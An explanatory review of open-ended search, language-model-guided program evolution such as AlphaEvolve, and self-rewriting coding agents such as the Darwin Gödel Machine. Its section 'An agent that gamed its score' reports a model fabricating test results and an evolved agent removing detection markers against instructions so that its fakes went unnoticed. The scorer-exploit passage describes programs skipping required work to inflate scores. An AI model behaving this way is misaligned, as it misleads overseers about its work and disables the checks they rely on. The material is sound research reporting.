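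A library that only recombines old works is harder to judge. If a program builds each book from ten passages in a fixed stock of 1,000, it can produce 10^30 books, but an observer who has learned the passages and the rule for combining them has nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues use this argument to deny that a language model trained on fixed data is open-ended, although the model might surprise a person with limited memory for a long time. Recombination can still produce novelty, since every new English book recombines familiar words. The library could keep producing novelty if something tested the combinations and later books built on the successful ones. The result of the activity statistics depends on whether they count passages or books. The library never gains a new passage, but it keeps gaining new books, which count as adaptations if selection makes some last longer than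 they would by chance.

Biological evolution is the best candidate for an open-ended process. Someone who knew only fish could hardly have predicted bats, yet fish anatomy helps make sense of a bat's skeleton. Bedau and his colleagues found that evolutionary activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds they compared it with. Whether evolution seems to progress still depends on what the observer records. For most of the time before the Cambrian explosion, a person who recorded only the shapes of animals would have reported no progress, while a chemist would have noticed the arrival of photosynthesis. An asteroid impact could also make the next species harder to predict for a while. The learnability condition doesn't allow such setbacks, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that does.

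### Does superhuman intelligence require it?

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system would have to find solutions nobody knows, and that people could use and check those solutions only if they could learn from them. A system is unlikely to gain the ability to find such solutions from existing data, because people seldom record in full how they arrived at a discovery. It would therefore have to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. AlphaGo did something similar within the game of Go. It found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, and people improved by studying them.

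AlphaGo also shows a gap in the argument. If its network had been permanently fixed after training, it would still have played Go at a superhuman level. The open-endedness was in the training that produced the network. Open-endedness may therefore be needed to create a superhuman system, or for one that must keep making discoveries, but a superhuman system doesn't have to be open-ended itself.

The learnability requirement raises a further difficulty, because an AI whose discoveries nobody could follow would not be open-ended for human observers but could still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an average player would eventually stop learning from AlphaZero's games, and that an observer who knew perfect play would never find them novel. They argue that a system people cannot understand is not worth building. That is a sensible requirement for safety, but it doesn't show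 that a system must be understandable to be superhuman.

They also accept that some fixed dataset could in principle produce superhuman intelligence, and claim only that collecting it in advance would be inefficient. They forecast that making models larger and training them on passive data would soon stop producing enough improvement. This is difficult to test because developers have since added reinforcement learning to the training of leading models, which fits their advice but makes it hard to know how far training on text alone would have gone.

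### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A system that generates its own problems needs a way to choose among them. Many of the problems it could learn from are trivial, such as endless new arrangements of the same cutlery. Any simple formula for novelty can also favor problems that count as new but aren't interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose, on the grounds that its training text includes a great deal about what people find interesting or boring.

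Their system estimates how quickly an agent's success at each task is changing, and favours tasks on which the agent is making progress. It also gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model classifies the others as interesting or boring. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. In one test, in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If an agent progressed equally on the interesting and boring tasks and not at all on the rest, the interesting tasks would get about 14 per cent of the training without the language model and 99.4 per cent with it.

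Agents trained this way did better than those whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone or at random. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were obvious repeats. The test shows that a language model can recognise what people already regard as repetition, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar idea that might matter later.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, uses a language model to write new tasks and their environments as code. The full archive of tasks does not fit into the model's input, so the model is given only a few related tasks when it writes a new one. A language model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting enough to add.

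The main objection to such a judge is that it relies on human taste. Lehman and Stanley argued in 2011 that the steps towards an ambitious goal are hard to recognise beforehand, and a model trained on human writing may reject the same unpromising steps that people would. *OMNI*, which both co-wrote, answers that people can often sense that an idea has potential without knowing where it will lead. This is plausible for science and play, where human curiosity has a good record, but less so for discoveries unlike any in the training data. If the judge never changes, a system that searches long enough may also learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. Human taste is still useful if the aim is to make discoveries that people can use.

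### Systems that keep going and systems that level off

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It counts the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because the obstacles came in a few fixed shapes. The enhanced version draws the ground with a small evolving network. Its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, or about 12 days on 750 processor cores, though it slowed slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues expect it to stop rising once no new course remains that the walker could physically cross.

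AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Hughes and colleagues report that its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. With a larger network and more tasks, it learned to handle a wider range of situations, which suggests that network size and the number of tasks had limited its learning.

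More recent experiments have not produced a clear exception. In the Core War study of 2026, warriors from separate runs became more alike in behaviour. Some of the same researchers had published a direct search for open-ended worlds in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2025. They used a model trained on images and captions to measure whether pictures of a simulated world kept differing from earlier ones. The search found simple rules comparable to Conway's Game of Life, a grid world in which each cell lives or dies according to its neighbours. But random starting patterns in the Game of Life usually settle into still or repeating shapes, so a high score over a limited run doesn't mean the novelty will last.

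Wang and colleagues argue that POET's algorithm could continue indefinitely in a world with enough left to discover. The experiments so far cannot test this, because they all used worlds with narrow, fixed rules. Tasks written as code allow a fairer test, since a programming language can describe any world a computer can simulate. The limits would then be which tasks the language model can generate, which of them its judge accepts, and how much computing power is available to train the agents.

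## Evolving programs with language models

A random edit to code nearly always breaks it. In the line `return width * height`, for example, replacing a random character will usually misspell a word, and the program stops with an error. The few versions that still run mostly calculate something else, such as the sum of the two numbers. Genetic programming avoids misspellings by swapping whole branches between programs, but people have to design these operations, and the operations don't depend on what the program is for.

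A language model trained on code produces a different kind of mutation, one that is usually an intelligible attempt at the task even if it fails or lowers the score. If told to improve a program that packs circles into a square, for example, the model might replace a regular grid with a staggered one, or add a step that enlarges each circle until it touches its neighbours.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, call language models used in this way "intelligent mutation operators". Joel Lehman and colleagues used one to evolve programs for simulated robots in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023, evolving a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and drawing millions of samples from a small language model. One of its successes was on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can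 choose in a grid with three positions along each dimension so that no three lie on a line.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples, and stronger language models improve its results, which was not true of FunSearch. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

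1. The system draws a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with proposed changes. Each change quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it.
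4. The system applies the changes to a copy of the parent, which produces the child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, and the system returns to step 1.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains a network to classify images. The prompt includes the parent program, with an accuracy of 86.2 per cent, and an earlier program, with 79.6 per cent. The model's reply increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. A random edit would hardly ever make two such changes together.

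Testing a candidate program can take far longer than writing it, up to about 100 hours of computing. The user can therefore order the tests by difficulty and drop a program that does badly on an easy test before running the longer ones. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) estimates that this reduced the computing needed for its experiments by a factor of about eight. The experiments used OpenEvolve, an open-source engine that resembles AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public.

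AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and from island models, in which several populations evolve separately so that one successful program does not take over all of them. In OpenEvolve, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that for most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution, rather than the solution itself. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Over a run, the most successful programs tend to shift from exploring widely to making fine adjustments.

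### Results in mathematics and computing

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 by 4 matrix consists of four 2 by 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 multiplications.

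Some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they either worked only in an arithmetic with two numbers or could not be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer. The method also gives correct results for real numbers, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three multiplications of real numbers.

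For this result, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that used gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. Over 15 mutations, it changed the program's training procedure, added random noise and introduced a penalty for entries that were not multiples of one half. The evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications a program achieved and how many of its random starts achieved that number. The second score gave partial credit to programs that matched the current record more reliably. The same approach improved on the known methods for 14 matrix sizes.

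A short formula from AlphaEvolve replaced the existing rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By Google's measurements, it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded on machines that had run out of either memory or processing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent compared with a version designed by experts, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It made another heavily optimised piece of code 32 per cent faster. It also found a way to simplify a chip design, but this was less significant because Google's other design tools found the same simplification independently.

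Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known result for 23 of them, usually by a little, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other 8. Some of the 36 known results it matched were already the best possible. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

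A few results did more than improve a number. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that worked for infinitely many cases. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a proof from the program, and AlphaProof turned this into a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

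Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an announcement from May, lists newer applications. All the figures come from the developer, and the announcement describes the experiments only briefly. It reports that AlphaEvolve cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent and produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. It also reports that a neural network for planning electricity grids found workable solutions in more than 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. Google says it now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips.

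The mathematical results are easier to verify independently because Google published the constructions. Other groups have matched or improved on several of the results with their own programs, some much simpler than AlphaEvolve.

### How much evolution contributes

AlphaEvolve's success could come from its language models, computing budget or expert advice as much as from evolution, so Novikov and colleagues tested a version without evolution, which gave the language model the same starting program every time. On matrix multiplication and a geometric problem, this version did clearly worse than the full system for the same share of the computing budget. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps. But the test removed the whole evolutionary loop, so it can't show whether AlphaEvolve needs an elaborate database or could just keep its best program.

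*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, and each prompt includes a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of 20 dollars for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method with rounds did so on six.

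Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept selection but dropped the database. Their method uses a language model to generate 512 edits to the best program so far, replaces that program with the highest-scoring result if it scores at least as high, and repeats. The table shows four problems from these studies. The first is to pack 26 circles into a square, with the sum of their radii as the score. The second, Paul Erdős's overlap problem, is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a number in one set and a number in the other occurs too often. The third is to find sets of numbers with few distinct sums but many distinct differences. The fourth is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions.

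| | Circles (higher is better) | Overlap (lower is better) | Sums and differences (higher is better) | Touching spheres (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record before AlphaEvolve | 2.6340 | 0.38093 | 1.1446 | 592 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | 0.38092 | 1.1584 | 593 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 | 0.3810 | 1.1095 | 402 |
| Independent sampling | 2.632 | 0.3811 | 1.1237 | 438 |
| Sampling in rounds | 2.63590 | 0.3812 | 1.1178 | 438 |
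| Hill Sampling | 2.63598 | 0.38090 | 1.1095 | not tested |

On circle packing, every method except independent sampling reached the old record. Hill Sampling reached its best result there in under five hours, using about 7,200 proposals from a small open model. On the other three problems, none of the 20-dollar methods reached the old record. Overall, they did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, though Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. None of the methods reproduced AlphaEvolve's success, which Gideoni and colleagues think probably relied on a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

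Hill Sampling is still an evolutionary algorithm, with one parent and 512 children in each generation. Its results suggest that selection and inheritance matter more than keeping a varied archive. Several of AlphaEvolve's creators later reached a similar conclusion in work on proofs of open theorems. Gideoni and colleagues note that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve in that work.

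Most comparisons of this kind count proposals, which can be misleading. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted tokens instead, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs as well as the task, so one proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 proposals each, and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. The table gives evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling:

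| Task | Equal number of proposals | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers between data centres | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Assigning work to language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

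Oved and colleagues conclude that most of evolution's advantage over sampling disappears when both have the same budget. The exception is the triangle task, which they attribute to a long path of possible improvements, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones. They acknowledge that their comparison favours sampling, because it stops at the largest budget their samples could cover, when the evolutionary methods had used about a fifth of their proposals and were still improving.

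Small differences can also be decisive in mathematics. AlphaEvolve improved the circle-packing record by less than 0.1 per cent, so a method that falls 1 to 4 per cent short cannot set one. More sampling would probably not have closed the gap, because the last doubling of the number of samples improved the circle-packing score by 0.00 per cent. Independent sampling may be the better choice for engineering tasks where a good solution is enough.

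*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives a practical example in which evolution helped. It compares ways of writing control programs for mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. The evolutionary methods kept improving with more proposals, while prompting without evolution gained little after the first few. The comparison limits runs by number of proposals, but allowing the simpler method more would not help much if its scores had really levelled off.

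*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that none of the developers had tested their system against a random search with an equal budget. Rankings among evolutionary methods can also be unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), one method ranked last of three on the data-transfer task when each was run once, but first when each was run forty times.

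### What the method cannot do alone

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answers, which excludes most experiments that people have to carry out by hand. The score also has to reward small improvements. For a problem about cylinders that touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues got better results by scoring the distances between the cylinders than they would have by counting contacts, because the count doesn't change until two cylinders touch.

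Evolution also exploits mistakes in a scorer. The transaction task was to carry out a batch of 100 transactions as quickly as possible, but the scorer didn't check that a schedule included all of them. One program carried out a single transaction from each batch, skipped the other 99 and scored about five times as high as the best independent sample. Selection then spread the trick until, in one run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, evolution's fivefold advantage shrank to 2 per cent. Only two of that method's forty runs had found the trick, so a developer who ran it once would probably have missed the flaw.

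A noisy scorer causes a similar problem, because the winner may have been lucky. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design scaffolds for answering mathematics questions. The designs that scored best during the search lost more than 10 per cent in accuracy on new questions. On these, they all did worse than a simple human-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

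People also choose the problem and how to state it, which can matter more than the search. For one inequality about a function and its frequencies, AlphaEvolve and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered more functions, all their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

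Georgiev and colleagues saw an even stronger effect in a problem about small sets of points in a *q* by *q* grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about *q*√*q*, without explaining how, and it soon found such sets. They report that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

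A run stores its discoveries in the database but usually does not change the language model's weights, so the model is no better at proposing edits when the next problem begins. Some newer systems train the model during the search. One of them, TTT-Discover, has a slightly better result than Hill Sampling on the overlap problem (0.380876 against 0.380898), but it used a much larger model, so the training may not be the reason.

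Beck and colleagues tested such training directly by updating the weights with an evolution strategy. The average program improved, but the best program was worse than the best one found without the update. Training for a higher average can make a model produce safe answers more often, whereas a search for record-breaking results depends on rare, exceptionally good answers.

### Is guided variation still Darwinian?

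A search of this kind meets Lewontin's three conditions. The programs differ, a child keeps much of its parent's code, and programs with higher scores tend to leave more children. The search belongs to the breeder scenario, since people write the scorer and control the copying. The mutations aren't blind in Campbell's sense, because the prompt shows the model which earlier attempts did well, but as Godfrey-Smith points out, evolution doesn't require blind mutation.

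Inheritance also works differently than in animals. A child program can include ideas from any program in the prompt used to generate it. When AlphaEvolve evolves search programs, each new one also starts from the best solution earlier programs found, although this solution is not part of their code. This is close to Lamarckian inheritance, because a program passes on what it found during its run.

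Independent sampling gives a rough measure of how much repeated selection adds to the model's own knowledge. It uses the same model and scorer but selects only once, when it picks the best sample. By this measure, repeated selection raised the score by about a quarter on the triangle task and not at all on the server task. The score from sampling alone comes from the model's knowledge of human code and mathematics, plus the choice of the best among thousands of attempts.

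That knowledge also limits what the search finds. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but needed the right combination of standard ideas. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Darwin used selection to explain how design could arise without a designer, but selection in AlphaEvolve builds on design already in the model.

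## AI agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but its own code stays the same throughout a run. A coding agent can also work on itself, because its scaffold is ordinary code. An edit that makes the agent better at programming may also make it better at editing itself again.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* presents a 2003 design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The original code contains axioms, or formal starting assumptions, that describe the hardware and the code itself, and a utility function that defines what the machine should achieve, such as the highest expected future reward. According to *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, the machine systematically generates programs paired with proofs until it finds a proof that letting the paired program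 rewrite its software will increase utility. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

Before the machine adopts a rewrite, it has to prove that adopting it is more useful than continuing to search for alternatives. Each rewrite is therefore globally optimal by the machine's own utility function, and the machine can't get stuck with a change that blocks a better one. But this guarantee depends on the axioms, and the machine can't adopt an improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

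In practice, hardly any useful change to an AI agent comes with a proof that it will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seemingly helpful change, adding a tool that runs tests. Its effect depends on the language model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to derive the behaviour of a model with billions of weights on problems that nobody has posed yet.

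The search would also take too long. The design can use Levin search, which gives a candidate program of *l* bits about 2^−*l* of the computing time. A candidate of only 100 bits would run about 10^30 times more slowly than it would alone. The machine could replace its search method with a faster one, but only after the slow search had found a proof that this would help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

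Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single agent that consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a simple scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them completely. The language model never changes. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, which an agent solves by changing the code until it passes tests that the agent can't see. Each cycle has five steps:

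1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
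5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards all other children.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be picked. Every agent has some chance of being picked unless it has a perfect score.

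After 80 cycles, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A separate run used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 exercises used for selection, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The smaller gain on the full set suggests that selection partly favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 exercises.

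One early child agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with a tool for editing a single passage, and many later agents built on it. Other changes made agents try a problem several times and have a language model choose the best answer. As in MAP-Elites, weaker variants could be useful ancestors, and the line leading to the best agent included two children that scored lower than their parents.

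### What self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
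| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, a bad edit became the starting point for all later edits, and the system made little progress. The most direct test of self-modification is the version in which the original agent made every edit. It achieved about 60 per cent of the full system's gain, so most of the improvement did not require agents to become better at editing agents. The remaining 40 per cent is evidence that agents did get better at it. In the full system, 51 per cent of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made the edits.

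Each version ran for the same number of cycles, but the full system cost more. A run of the full system on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars, compared with about 10,000 dollars each for the versions without an archive or without self-modification. On Polyglot, the full system solved five more of the 50 exercises than the version without self-modification. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, so its result was not due to luck.

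The SWE-bench scores are now a poor measure of programming ability, though they are still useful for comparing methods that used the same model and tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed. It reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

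### An agent that gamed its score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such fake records became part of the model's input, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers ran a separate 150 cycles to try to fix this fault. The scaffold inserted special markers whenever it used a tool, and if the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted this as a fake. Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, and its lineage had tried methods such as deleting fake results from the model's output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scorer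 couldn't detect the fake results it still produced.

The researchers discovered the trick by reading the archive's record of code changes. They had hidden the detection code from the agents, which gamed the scoring more often when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent the trick, because the scorer relied on markers from other code that the agents could edit.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

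An agent that scores well may still produce children that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group including Schmidhuber introduced in 2025, therefore evaluates an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the machine's measure, clade metaproductivity, as the combined performance of the clade, which estimates the agent's potential for further improvement.

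Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the calculation. If the members of a clade have solved *S* tasks and failed *F* in total, the system draws a random number from a distribution with the mean

(1 + *S*)/(2 + *S* + *F*)

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Suppose agent A solved six of ten tasks and its two children solved three of ten each. Its clade has 12 successes and 18 failures, which gives a mean of 0.41. Agent B solved five of ten, but its children solved six and seven, so its clade's mean is 0.59. B is therefore more likely to become the parent, even though A itself solved more tasks. The randomness gives agents with few results a chance to be chosen.

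The designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade metaproductivity would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system can only estimate it from existing ones. The theorem gives a reason to look at descendants, but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is good.

### Sharing experience between agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit starts from one agent's failure at one task, even if another agent in the archive has already solved that task. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let two parent agents share their earlier edits and failure records, and each parent uses both sets to produce a child. The system selects parents for high scores and for solving an unusual combination of tasks.

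Group-Evolving Agents reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents reached 56.7 and 68.3 per cent. Both systems switched partway through from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison between them is fair. But because of that switch, the group method's rise from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent can't be attributed to evolution alone.

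The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine and adds two kinds of edit. The first compares one agent's attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness. The second compares agents from different lineages on the same task. The agent being edited works out what the other did differently and adapts that to its own scaffold, rather than copying the other's code.

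Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model in which a task succeeds only if all the scaffold features it needs are correct. If one task that needs ten features fails, any of the ten could be at fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault but shares only two of those features, only those two could be responsible. But if the failures have different causes, comparing them can point to the wrong features.

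The system raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent with a fixed Qwen model. The same scaffold reached 96.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though part of that score is probably due to the stronger model.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) extends the comparison to the whole population. Before an agent edits itself, a language model compares every available attempt at the chosen task. For one task, it found that six of 17 attempts had succeeded and ten had produced no code change. Allowing more retries had not reliably helped. The agent chosen as the parent could finish without checking whether it had changed any code, so its child added that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

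Yan and colleagues compared this population-centred evolution with Group-Evolving Agents, using the same models, starting scaffold and number of generations:

| | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Polyglot, 225 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 52.0% | 65.1% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 68.9% | 90.8% |
| Population-centred evolution | 72.1% | 96.7% |

The new method also used 36 per cent fewer tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 59 per cent fewer on Polyglot. These figures come from one main run of each method per benchmark. In one additional run on SWE-bench Verified and two on Polyglot, the new method again found agents with higher scores on the tasks used for selection.

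### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed edit, and the agents can't change it. That procedure is specific to programming. Also, an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it.

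On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tested them on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, their median accuracy in predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 71 per cent. This exaggerates the gain, because the first agent scored 0 only by giving answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0 on both tasks. When the researchers rewrote its improvement procedure for these tasks, it reached 59 per cent in predicting acceptance, which was not significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' result.

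The hyperagents had added useful features to their improvement procedure, including a record of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions. According to one note, the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers because the previous edit had overcorrected. The next edit set stricter criteria for rejection.

To test whether the evolved procedure works on other tasks, the researchers used it, unchanged for 50 iterations, to improve agents at grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. The median gain was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for the original procedure. Transferring only the evolved code for solving tasks gave a gain of 0.10. The agents had therefore learned something general about improving agents, although part of the gain again came from putting answers in the required format.

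### What varies and who selects

In all these systems, the genotype is the scaffold, and a child inherits its parent's scaffold except for the parts that the edit changes. Language models write the edits, so variation is directed. The systems differ mainly in how they choose parents and what information they use for an edit:

| System | Preferred parents | Information used for an edit |
|---|---|---|
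| Darwin Gödel Machine | High score, few working children | One agent's failure at one task |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Successful clade | One agent's failure at one task |
| Group-Evolving Agents | High score, unusual set of solved tasks | Failures and earlier edits of two parents |
| Hyperagents | High score, few working children | Whatever the agent's own procedure looks up in the archive |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Successful clade | One failure, or a comparison of two attempts |
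| Population-centred evolution | Same rule as Group-Evolving Agents | All available attempts at one task |

The evolving agents don't change the language model's weights, and people choose the tests and write the selection rule. This is the breeder scenario, even though each agent edits its own code. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents, but they kept the rule fixed for their main results. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while solving a problem, which is closer to learning by an individual than to evolution.

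### Do the gains carry over and compound?

The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. In the other direction, the gain was only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. Results with other language models were just as uneven:

| Test | Language model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
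| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

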